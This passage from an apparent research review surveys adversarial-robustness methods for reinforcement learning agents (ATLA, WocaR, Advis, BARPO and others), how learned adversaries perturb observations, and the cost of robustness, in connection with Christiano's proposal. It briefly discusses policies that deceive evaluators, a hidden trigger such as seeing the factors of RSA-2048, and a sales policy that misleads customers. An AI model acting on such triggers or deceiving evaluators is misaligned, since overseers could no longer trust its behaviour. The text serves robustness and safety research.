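Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the adversary can make the policy take any of three actions, with worst-case values of 10, 8 and 6. A fourth action is worth −50, but no permitted observation would make the policy take it, so it doesn't count. The target uses the lowest value the adversary can cause, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If training changes the policy so that the adversary can no longer cause the action worth 6, the target rises to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. As updates carry the lowest value back to earlier states, the network learns that the route past the bomb is dangerous long before the agent gets there.

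The policy then trains on three losses together:

L = L_ordinary + κ₁L_worst + κ₂L_smooth

L_worst encourages actions with high values in Q̲. L_smooth resembles SA-PPO's penalty but is weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong.

Liang and colleagues prove that the exact version of the update converges to the lowest value an adversary with budget ε can force. In practice, the calculated ranges may include actions that no permitted observation could cause. If a loose range included the action worth −50, the target would fall from 6.4 to −44, and the policy might avoid a good route. Tighter ranges would reduce this error.

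### Training against a learned adversary: ATLA and PA-ATLA

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, distinguish errors made by the neural network from weaknesses in the policy itself. In their example, an agent moves through a small grid with a target and several traps. It looks up its actions in an exact table, which rules out network errors. An adversary that shifts the agent's apparent position by one square can still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers past observations and actions can work out roughly where the agent is, and it recovers almost all the lost reward.

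Their method, ATLA, trains a second network as the adversary. This network receives the true state and proposes a change to the observation, which the program trims to fit the budget. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the agent on episodes in which the adversary alters its observations.
2. Keep the agent fixed and train the adversary, giving it a reward of −r whenever the agent earns r.

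The adversary can plan ahead because it learns from the agent's whole return. It may let the agent act normally for a while and then steer it into states where it will earn little reward, whereas a simpler attack might only prevent the best action at each step.

ATLA's basic objective has no separate term for performance without an adversary. The agent always trains on altered observations, so it performs well on unaltered ones only if the skills it learns under attack carry over. Zhang and colleagues got their most robust agents by combining ATLA with both a policy that has memory and SA-PPO's penalty. Increasing the penalty's weight without a learned adversary didn't make a simulated hopping robot as robust, and at the highest weight the robot did much worse even without an attack.

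An ATLA adversary must choose a complete altered observation at every step. In an Atari video game, this is an image with thousands of pixels, although the agent has at most 18 actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) makes the search smaller by splitting the adversary into two parts. A trained "director" decides how to change the agent's action probabilities, for example by making it more likely to move left. An "actor", which needs no training, then searches for an observation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director gives the strongest possible attack. PA-ATLA uses this adversary in ATLA's alternating loop.

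The actor needs access to the internals of the agent's network, which a developer has. The proof assumes a perfect director, which training may not find. The agent may also overfit to one particular adversary. Liang and colleagues suggest this may have happened to a simulated walking robot trained with PA-ATLA, which they observed hopping on one leg.

### Reweighting ordinary episodes: Advis

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) presents Advis, a method that estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes the agent has already completed. Advis avoids the extra episodes that learned adversaries need and the extra network that WocaR needs.

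Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.8, which returns 10, and accelerates with probability 0.2, which returns −5. Its ordinary return is 7. An adversary could, within the budget, reduce the probability of braking to 0.6 and raise that of accelerating to 0.4. To estimate the return under this attack without running it, Advis weights the braking episodes by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the accelerating ones by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 × (−5) = 4.

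In a longer episode, Advis multiplies the weights for successive actions, so the estimate includes the effects of repeated attacks. The products can become very small or very large. After ten steps, an episode in which the agent always brakes has a weight of about 0.06, while one in which it always accelerates has a weight of 1,024. A few unusual episodes can then dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with a small budget, using short stretches of each episode, and rescaling or capping the weights.

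The training loss is the ordinary PPO loss plus one of three robustness losses. The first rewards a high estimated return under attack. The other two penalise the gap between the ordinary return and the return under attack, but one of them ignores cases where the return under attack is higher. No single loss worked best in every environment. Penalising the gap can favour a policy that earns 4 with or without an attack over one that earns 7 normally and 4 under attack. The ordinary loss has to stop training from closing the gap by lowering the ordinary return.

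No reweighting can reveal a disaster that is missing from the recorded episodes.

### Which parts of the system become robust

The following table describes the PPO versions of these methods.

| Method | Trained for the worst case | Combination with ordinary training | Accounts for attacks over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Policy | Adds a weighted penalty | No |
| RADIAL | Policy | Averages two losses | No |
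| WocaR | Policy and an extra value network | Adds two weighted losses | Yes |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | Policy and value function | Replaces ordinary episodes with attacked ones | Yes |
| Advis | Policy | Adds a weighted loss | Yes |

PPO uses its value function only during training, so a developer who cares only about the finished policy can leave the value function unprotected. Christiano's system also uses its value function to guide its search, so applying SA-PPO, RADIAL or Advis to its policy would not protect the search from the value function's errors. WocaR's extra network is closer to what Christiano's system needs because it identifies states from which the return could fall sharply, although a search could exploit that network's errors too.

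### Inputs these adversaries cannot reach

Learned adversaries can miss failures that are within their budget. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of Sun and colleagues' adversary, each with different training settings, against six kinds of robust agent. The settings that produced the strongest attacks on one kind of agent were often ineffective against another. So an agent may look robust only because nobody has tuned an adversary against it.

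The budget excludes most of the triggers that worry Christiano. In Liang and colleagues' Atari experiments, the adversary could change the brightness of each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, so it couldn't draw a new object on the screen or write out the factors of RSA-2048. Over many steps it may steer the agent into unusual situations, but each observation still has to resemble the true one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may not respect such a budget. An attacker might, for example, stick a conspicuous patch on an object.

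The calculated ranges are similarly limited, because they describe the network's behaviour only near the observations the developer checks. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for methods like theirs, because such methods can't certify anything about data the network hasn't seen. In a robust Markov decision process, nature can make much larger changes, but only those the developer included in the uncertainty set.

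These adversaries are also trained to find low returns rather than unacceptable behaviour, so they aren't rewarded for finding cases where a policy gets a high return by deceiving its evaluators. A developer could instead reward the adversary whenever an evaluator judged the agent's behaviour unacceptable, and leave the rest of ATLA's training loop unchanged. But an adversary that never happened to cause such behaviour would get the same reward in every episode and have nothing to learn from.

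A larger budget would let the adversary reach more triggers, but it would also make the agent's observations less informative. If the budget were large enough to make any state look like any other, a robust policy would have to ignore its observations, even on ordinary inputs.

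## Whether one policy can be best on both measures

Training for the worst case may lower average performance because no policy does well on both measures, in which case better training cannot help. Or such a policy may exist, but training may fail to find it.

A commenter on the online post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* separated the question of whether a suitable policy exists from whether training can find it. The post was about a different kind of extra training. It asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would play nearly as well if its developers had also trained it to answer questions. The commenter first considered whether there is a policy that plays StarCraft and answers questions but is only slightly larger than one that just plays. The commenter called this a key premise of the whole project and thought it reasonably likely, because the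 program only has to answer questions about things it already knows. The commenter then asked whether training on both goals at once could find that policy in only slightly more time, and answered "probably yes".

For average and worst-case return, the first question has a definite answer in some tasks, and it differs from task to task.

### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the average return that a developer gives up by choosing the policy with the best worst case:

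price = J(π_avg) − J(π_worst)

Here π_avg has the highest average return J, and π_worst has the highest worst-case return W. If several policies tie for the highest W, π_worst is the one with the highest J. One policy is best on both measures exactly when π_worst has the same average return as π_avg.

In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) calculate how much average return a worst-case policy gives up when managing a machine that wears out. In each period, the operator either repairs the machine or leaves it alone. The machine earns 20 per period through seven stages of wear and nothing in the eighth. A period of repair earns 18 or 10, depending on how long the repair takes. The designer has estimated the probabilities that determine how fast the machine deteriorates, but each estimate may be slightly wrong. The returns below are scaled so that the ordinary best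 policy earns 100 if the estimates are right.

| Largest error in any probability | Worst case of the ordinary policy | Return of the robust policy if the estimates are right | Worst case of the robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.74 | 99.28 | 91.90 |
| 0.07 | 88.56 | 98.53 | 89.09 |
| 0.09 | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 |

With errors of up to 0.09, raising the worst case by 1.16 points lowers the average by 2.19. With errors of up to 0.05, raising the worst case by only 0.16 points lowers the average by 0.72. The two goals conflict here, but both the loss in average performance and the gain in the worst case are small.

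These figures assume that the errors at each stage of wear can vary separately. Goyal and Grand-Clement also kept the machine and the estimates the same but changed which errors they considered possible. In this second model, the probabilities at every stage depend on 12 shared factors, so an error in one factor affects several stages at once. The robust policy was then identical to the ordinary one, so it lost no average performance at any of the three error levels.

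In the shared-factor model, at least one policy with the best worst case is provably also the ordinary best policy for one of the environments in the uncertainty set. That policy performs worse than the best policy for the environment the system actually meets when the two environments require different actions.

Ignoring the worst case can reduce a policy's worst-case return far more than it does for this machine. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that the worst case of an ordinary policy can be roughly as bad as that of an arbitrary policy. They construct a task with two possible environments in which the ordinary policy's worst-case return is at least c/(1 − γ) below the best achievable, where c is a positive constant. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is at least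 a fraction c of that limit.

In a simple example of the same kind, a delivery robot chooses once between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge earns 1 per step if it is standing and 0 if it has collapsed, while the tunnel earns 0.9 per step in either case. With γ at 0.99, a robot that assumes the bridge is standing earns a discounted return of 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a robot that takes the tunnel earns 90. Taking the tunnel therefore lowers the return by 10 when the bridge is standing and raises the worst-case return by 90.

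Suppose the tunnel also earns 1 per step. The robot can then take it without losing any return. But a developer who never considers a collapse has no reason to prefer the tunnel, and the robot may still end up at the bridge with a return of 0. Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem therefore shows that neglecting the worst case can be disastrous, but it does not establish how much return is lost by accounting for it.

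There is also a ceiling on the price when the uncertainty is small and the task changes smoothly. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision*, compare the best ordinary return with the best worst-case return. If the designer's estimate is right, their bound simplifies to

difference ≤ ρ · L_r(1 + γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)]

where ρ is the size of the uncertainty set, and L_r and L_P measure how sharply the rewards and the transition probabilities can change from one situation to a similar one. The bound also limits the price, because the robust policy always earns at least its worst-case return.

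In one example, an agent repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets a dollar on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last. With a discount factor γ of 0.45, the bound is about 2.64ρ, so if nature can shift the number of heads by 0.1 on average, robustness costs at most 26 cents. With γ at 0.99 and both L_r and L_P equal to 1, the bound is 19,900ρ, which is of little use unless the uncertainty is tiny.

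### Observations that hide the right action

The conflict can be much worse when an adversary alters what the agent sees. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial setting, give an example with three states and two actions, staying and moving on. Moving on leads from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and otherwise earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, an agent that takes the rewarded action at every step earns 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

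| Policy | Return without an attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right action for the state observed | 100 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 from state 1, 100 from states 2 and 3 | The same |
| Always move on | About 33 | About 33 |

No policy that relies on the current observation alone can be best on both measures. To earn 100 from every state without an attack, a policy must move on in state 1 and stay in the other two. The adversary can then show it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else, so every action is wrong. The adversary can't exploit the random policy, which ignores its observations. A policy that also ignores them but stays 90% of the time does better, earning between 61 and 66 depending on the starting state.

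Zhang and colleagues use the same example to prove that there may be no policy with the best worst case from every state. The policy that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack, and to match it, a policy must stay in those states whatever it sees. The adversary can make state 1 look the same, so such a policy also stays in state 1 for ever and earns 0, while the random policy earns 50 from there. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends the result to several agents acting together.

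This result compares worst cases from different starting states, although researchers often cite it as a sign that robustness and performance conflict. If the developer fixes how often episodes begin in each state, some policy in this example has the highest worst-case return. The drop from 100 to 0 is the evidence of a conflict with average performance.

Even that conflict arises only if the agent has no memory. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can track its position by remembering its own actions, so it can move on once and then stay for ever. It earns 100 with or without the attack. Memory helped in the same way in the grid example from Zhang and colleagues.

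### When the best action survives the attack

The adversary in the three-state example is powerful because it can make the agent's best action look wrong. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rule this out by assuming that any state the adversary may show the agent has the same best action as the true state. They prove that, under this assumption, the ordinary best policy also has the best worst case from every state.

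An agent with the ordinary best policy takes the best action for the state it observes. By assumption, that action is also best in the true state, so the agent earns as much under attack as it would without an adversary. No policy can earn more than that, so robustness requires no loss of average performance.

Taken literally, the assumption is very strict. Suppose an agent can be anywhere along a corridor, and its best action is to go left near one end and right near the other. The best action must change at some point, and positions on either side of that point have different best actions however close together they are. The assumption therefore fails near that point for any perturbation budget ε above zero. It can hold everywhere only if the same action is best throughout the corridor, or if gaps wider than ε separate the positions where the best action differs.

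Li and colleagues accept that there are exceptions but argue that they are negligible. They estimate that when d numbers describe the state, the exceptions make up about εᵈ of all states, which is 10⁻²⁰ for ε = 0.01 and d = 10. Their proof covers the case where two actions tie for best at only a finite number of points. But when the values of two actions vary smoothly, the states where they tie usually form a boundary, such as a curve across a plane or a surface through a room. The share of states within ε of a boundary is proportional to ε, whatever d is. For a flat boundary across the middle of a unit cube, the share is 2ε, or 2% for ε = 0.01.

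An agent can also spend a large share of its time in a small share of the states. For example, a robot that balances a pole pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans. If it balances well, the pole is nearly always close to upright, where the best push switches between left and right.

Mistakes near such a boundary usually lose little reward, though, because the two actions are worth almost the same. If the value of each action changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, a policy that confuses two states ε apart loses at most 2Lε at that step and 2Lε/(1 − γ) over a whole episode. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.2 points out of a possible 100. In smooth tasks like this, the ordinary best policy is already nearly robust even though the assumption fails.

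The serious exceptions are points where the value drops suddenly, which are also where disasters happen. Suppose a car approaching a wall at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres it can safely drive on, but at 39 it is too late to brake. The ordinary best policy brakes at 40. If an adversary can add 5 metres to the measured distance, the car brakes at a true distance of 35 metres and hits the wall. Li and colleagues allow for such sudden changes in their proof and treat the points where they occur as rare, but a single such point is enough to cause the crash.

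No policy here is best on both measures, but one comes very close. It brakes when the measured distance to the wall is 45 metres, so it always stops in time, and without an attack it stops 5 metres short of the wall.

Such a margin can also greatly reduce average performance. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a speed-limit sign altered in a way the agent can't detect. If someone can make a 30 sign look like a 60 sign, a car that must never break the true limit has to drive at 30 wherever it sees a 60. Its journeys on genuine 60 roads then take twice as long, even if nobody ever alters a sign. A map or a view of the surrounding houses would remove most of this delay, because the adversary would have to alter those too.

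In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the assumption part of their problem definition. In their intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP), the adversary may show only states with the same best action as the true one. The theorem then holds without exceptions, but only for adversaries that follow this rule. To support the restriction, they report that two standard attacks on neural networks rarely changed the best action. That is plausible for Atari games, where a person would still make the same move after a slight change in each pixel's brightness, but less plausible for the car, whose sensor reports a single number.

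Even if the ordinary best policy is robust in such games, agents trained in the ordinary way are easy to attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training only approximates the best policy, and an approximation that is very accurate on average can still be fragile. Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses wrongly only in 50 evenly spaced slivers, each 0.00001 wide. It is wrong in only 0.05% of states, but every state is within 0.01 of a sliver, so an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the average error is. In their example, keeping the largest error small confines the danger to states near the boundary between actions.

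Training may therefore not reach a policy that is best on both measures, even when one exists. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that in practice it usually doesn't.

### The same dispute about image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers debated this question earlier. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task where the conflict is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. Thousands of other features are each very weakly correlated with the class, but their average identifies it more than 99% of the time.

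These weak features are predictive but fragile. If there are 10,000 of them, each might average 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with random variation of about 1. An adversary that can shift every feature by 0.06 makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, while barely changing the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 99% is right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data or a better network can't change this, because no classifier can do better than 95% without the fragile features.

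The main reply was that real photographs may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, any two images of different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual adversary can change each value by at most 0.031. An altered image therefore stays closer to its original than to any image of another class, so some classifier is perfect on both measures for those images. The measurement covers only the images in the collection, and other photographs could lie closer together.

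This condition matches Li and colleagues' assumption, except that the gaps are between classes rather than between states with different best actions. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that training can create a trade-off even when one predictor is perfect on both measures, because a limited set of examples isn't enough to identify that predictor. Adding unlabelled examples reduced the trade-off.

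The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on about 94% of unaltered images and 74% of attacked ones, while ordinary classifiers exceed 99% on unaltered images. They also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some alterations had made the original class unrecognisable. The attack changed the right answer for those images, so a classifier should not be expected to give the original one. Most of the remaining gap seems to arise because training fails to find better classifiers, although no one has shown that a perfect classifier exists for all natural photographs.

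### The case that acceptable behaviour need not conflict

All these results concern the highest worst-case return, but Christiano's proposal requires only acceptable behaviour. In the car example, the best action changes suddenly at 40 metres, but braking is acceptable at every distance from which the car can still stop. The policy needs only an action that is acceptable in every state that could have produced its observation, even if that action isn't the best one in the true state.

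The argument that this need not conflict with average performance has three premises:

1. In every situation, some acceptable action is available.
2. The policy can recognise such an action.
3. Choosing it costs little on ordinary inputs.

If all three hold, the developer can replace each unacceptable action of the ordinary best policy with little loss in average return. If the safer policy acts differently in a share q of ordinary episodes and loses at most M in return in each of them, its average return falls by at most qM.

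Whether an acceptable action is available depends on what the policy did earlier. If the car enters fog at 20 metres a second and can see only 30 metres ahead, it can't stop for a wall that comes into view, so no acceptable action is left. The policy has to slow down to about 17 metres a second before it enters the fog, and it loses time on every foggy road, including the great majority without a wall. The premise can hold throughout a journey, but only if the policy gives up some speed in advance.

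Uncertain observations cause a harder problem. Suppose a train is coming and a car can't tell whether it is just before a railway crossing or already on the tracks. The car should stop in the first case and keep driving in the second, and the wrong choice is disastrous in either. Each state has an acceptable action, but no single action is acceptable in both. Under Christiano's definition, a crash here would not count as a catastrophe, because nobody could fairly expect the policy to tell the two states apart. This preserves the premise by narrowing the guarantee, without making the passengers any safer.

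Recognition is often easier than the adversary's task. A policy that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must already check for them, so a safe version could use the same check to do nothing instead. More generally, a policy that skilfully pursues a harmful goal has to work out which actions advance that goal. The commenter's reasoning about AlphaStar applies here too, since a policy that already has this knowledge may need only a little extra work to use it for a second purpose. This supports the premise for malign failures but not for benign ones, where the policy causes harm because it doesn't understand the situation.

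Some harmful actions are impossible to recognise reliably. Suppose people ask a policy to run computer programs. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do. A policy that must never run a harmful program therefore has to refuse some harmless ones, and q is the share of ordinary programs that it can't confirm are harmless. Running those programs on an isolated machine would reduce the loss in average performance, because the policy could still do most of what people asked.

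Forbidding unacceptable acts reduces return on ordinary inputs only slightly if those acts contribute little to the ordinary policy's return, but they may contribute a lot. Suppose a sales policy earns 100 a day, and 15 of that comes from customers who buy only because it misleads them. If misleading customers is unacceptable, no acceptable policy can keep that 15, however well the developer trains it. People may not regard this as a real loss, since the reward was supposed to represent satisfied customers. But a competitor without the rule would still earn the extra 15, and Christiano's condition is about keeping up with competitors.

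## Measured effects on performance in simulated control and Go

Even when one policy is best both with and without an attack, training may not find it. In December 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether training finds such a policy, using simulated robots that most studies in this field use. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. Each robot earns reward mainly for moving forward.

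One study compared policies trained with ordinary PPO to policies trained purely for the maximin objective, which counts only the return under the strongest attack. Because results vary a lot between training runs, the study ran each method 17 times and reported the median policy. It then tested that policy against six attacks, ranging from random noise to adversaries trained by reinforcement learning.

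In each cell below, the first number is the ordinary return (with no attack) and the second is the worst score (the lowest return under any of the six attacks).

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Pure maximin | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
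| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Pure maximin training lowered the ordinary return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but it raised the worst score on all four robots. On Ant, an attack reduced the maximin policy's return by only about 4%, but its return without an attack was already lower than SA-PPO's return under the strongest attack.

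The maximin policy gave up the most ordinary return, but it did not have the best worst score. SA-PPO, which adds a robustness penalty to ordinary training, beats it on both measures on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Most of the maximin policy's loss must therefore come from training that failed to find better policies, rather than from a trade-off with robustness.

The effect is even clearer on Humanoid, a robot that is much harder to control and whose observations contain 348 numbers. Ordinary PPO earned a return of 5,227, while pure maximin training earned 551. Although maximin training optimizes only for the worst case, it also reduced the lowest return under the four attacks that Li and colleagues tried on this robot, from 910 with ordinary PPO to 522.

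### Why training stalls at poor policies

Methods like PPO improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small change helps. Li and colleagues prove, under standard smoothness assumptions, that maximin training approaches such a stopping point, which may not be the best policy. Ordinary training has the same limitation, but they argue that a strong adversary creates many more poor stopping points.

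One constructed example has a poor state, a good state and two actions, which we can picture as working and resting. In the poor state, working gives a reward of −0.45 and has a 30% chance of leading to the good state, while resting gives −0.1 and has a 1% chance. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent has an 80% chance of staying there if it works and a 1% chance if it rests.

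With γ at 0.9, the best policy is to work in both states. The adversary can make either state look like the other, but this policy takes the same action regardless of the observation, so it is also the best policy under attack. The table gives returns averaged over the two starting states.

| Policy | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work 10% of the time, only in the good state | −0.62 | −0.82 |
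| Work 10% of the time, only in the poor state | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Work 10% of the time in both states | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Always work | 1.03 | 1.03 |

If training starts from the policy that always rests, ordinary training can improve it by making the agent work a little in the good state, and further small improvements lead to the best policy. Under attack, the adversary swaps the two states, so the same change makes the agent work in the poor state and rest in the good one. Every small change to the starting policy lowers the return under attack, so training stays at −0.65 although a return of 1.03 is possible.

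Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended in a trap like this, even in a simple task. The strongest adversary does the most damage to fragile policies, and the route from a poor robust policy to a good one often passes through fragile ones. The Humanoid result fits this explanation, but nobody can map all the possible policies for large networks, so the evidence for it comes from small examples and from where training ended up.

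### Weakening the adversary

Li and colleagues' proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker adversary that looks for the altered observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, whether or not the change does any harm.

In the two-state example, such an adversary always swaps the states. A policy that works 10% of the time in the poor state and never in the good state now returns −0.62 under attack instead of −0.82, because the swap makes it work in the good state. Training can therefore improve on the policy that always rests, and from there it can reach the policy that always works in small steps.

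SA-PPO searches for the same kind of observation but directly penalises the change in the policy's behaviour. BARPO trains the policy to choose good actions when it receives that observation, so its behaviour may still change a lot if the new actions are good. The full version of BARPO also includes the ordinary PPO loss.

BARPO's ordinary return was 20% higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper and 2% higher on Walker2d, but 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. On all four robots, its worst score was also the best of any method tested. The next table separates the effects of the weaker adversary and the ordinary loss.

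| Training | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversary | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Strongest adversary and ordinary loss | 4,997 / 1,085 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| Weaker adversary | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| Weaker adversary and ordinary loss | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding the ordinary loss restored more of the ordinary return than any other change did, while using a weaker adversary raised the worst score the most. A developer who trains only for the worst case therefore loses a lot of performance that adding the ordinary objective would recover.

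On HalfCheetah, there is still some conflict between ordinary return and worst score. Raising the weight on BARPO's robustness loss from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the ordinary return by 296 points and raises the worst score by 2,432. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 1 lowers the ordinary return by another 994 points and raises the worst score by only 255. On Hopper, a weight of 0.3 gives better results on both measures than either 0.1 or 1.

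No robust policy can have a higher ordinary return than the best ordinary policy, so BARPO's gains over ordinary PPO, 20% on Hopper and 27% on Humanoid, show that ordinary PPO had stopped well short of the best policy. A robust policy that loses only a little return compared with such a weak baseline may lose more compared with the best that ordinary training can do.

### Comparison with a stronger ordinary method

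In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) used a different baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is off-policy, meaning it can keep learning from stored experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. Their two robust versions, VALT-EPS and VALT-SOFT, use the agent's own value function to work out how an adversary would attack. They also tested SAC with SA-PPO's penalty added. Each worst score here is the lowest under eight kinds of attack.

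| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with SA-PPO's penalty | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On Ant, VALT-SOFT raised the worst score by 4,710 points. Its ordinary return was 136 points higher than ordinary SAC's, but SAC's returns had a standard deviation of 1,852 across episodes, so the result is best read as no measurable loss. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's penalty raised the worst score from 337 to 5,180 and lowered the ordinary return by less than 1%. On Hopper, ordinary SAC was already robust without any adversary in training. SAC rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, which earlier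 research had linked to robustness against other kinds of change.

On HalfCheetah, by contrast, both VALT methods earned about 45% less than ordinary SAC, which earned 10,985. An agent trained in alternation with a learned adversary had an ordinary return of 7,487, 32% less than SAC.

On the same robot, BARPO's score of 4,837 is 4% below ordinary PPO's but 56% below ordinary SAC's. The comparison across the two studies is rough because they used different training set-ups, but SAC is the more relevant baseline, since a competitor would use the best ordinary method available.

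The conflict on HalfCheetah may come partly from the task itself, not only from a failure of training. Random noise within the perturbation budget alone cut ordinary SAC's return from 10,985 to 6,411. The fastest way of running probably depends on precise observations, and if so, any policy that tolerates altered observations must run more slowly.

Nakanishi and colleagues also found that the mix of training data matters. On Ant, VALT-SOFT became too pessimistic to learn properly when all its observations were altered during data collection. Altering half of the observations generally worked well. Li and colleagues similarly saw a benefit from keeping the ordinary loss.

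### Testing the defences against 2,328 attackers

All the worst scores so far depend on which attackers researchers tried. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much more demanding test. They trained 2,328 adversaries against each agent, whereas earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. The adversaries, some of which used the team's own method, Advis, came from three families of attack, with many combinations of training settings in each.

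| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| WocaR | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| Advis | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Several methods that had looked robust scored far lower in these tests. WocaR's worst score on Walker2d was 185, compared with 3,791 in the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues and 1,064 in those by Li and colleagues. ATLA's worst score on HalfCheetah was 343, compared with 3,504 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests.

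Some of the collapse may come from differences in the experiments rather than from stronger attackers. Andam and colleagues wrote their own versions of the older methods and used a newer version of the simulator. They also tested each method alone, whereas earlier researchers had often added the SA-PPO penalty to other methods, including ATLA.

Results on Walker2d also suggest that small tests miss serious weaknesses. SA-PPO has a higher average return than Advis against the worst 5% of attackers, but a lower one against the worst 1%. A few attackers do much more damage than the rest. If one attacker in 50 can break a policy, a researcher who tries 30 at random has about a 55% chance of missing every such attacker.

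Advis had the highest worst score on all three robots, but its ordinary return was the lowest of the six methods on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues give no results for ordinary PPO, so their results don't directly show how much ordinary return each method loses. But other methods' results show that a policy can earn more than Advis does, which puts Advis at least 27% below the best achievable ordinary return on Hopper and at least 28% below it on Walker2d.

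On HalfCheetah, Advis's return without an attack was only about 2.5% lower than SA-PPO's, and its worst score was better. But both methods were well below the best performance without an attack. WocaR's return was 5,666, and SAC's was much higher.

Even Advis is robust only to attacks within the budget it was trained for. On Walker2d, its worst return against one of the three families of attack was 3,190 at its training budget of 0.05, but 910 when the budget was doubled.

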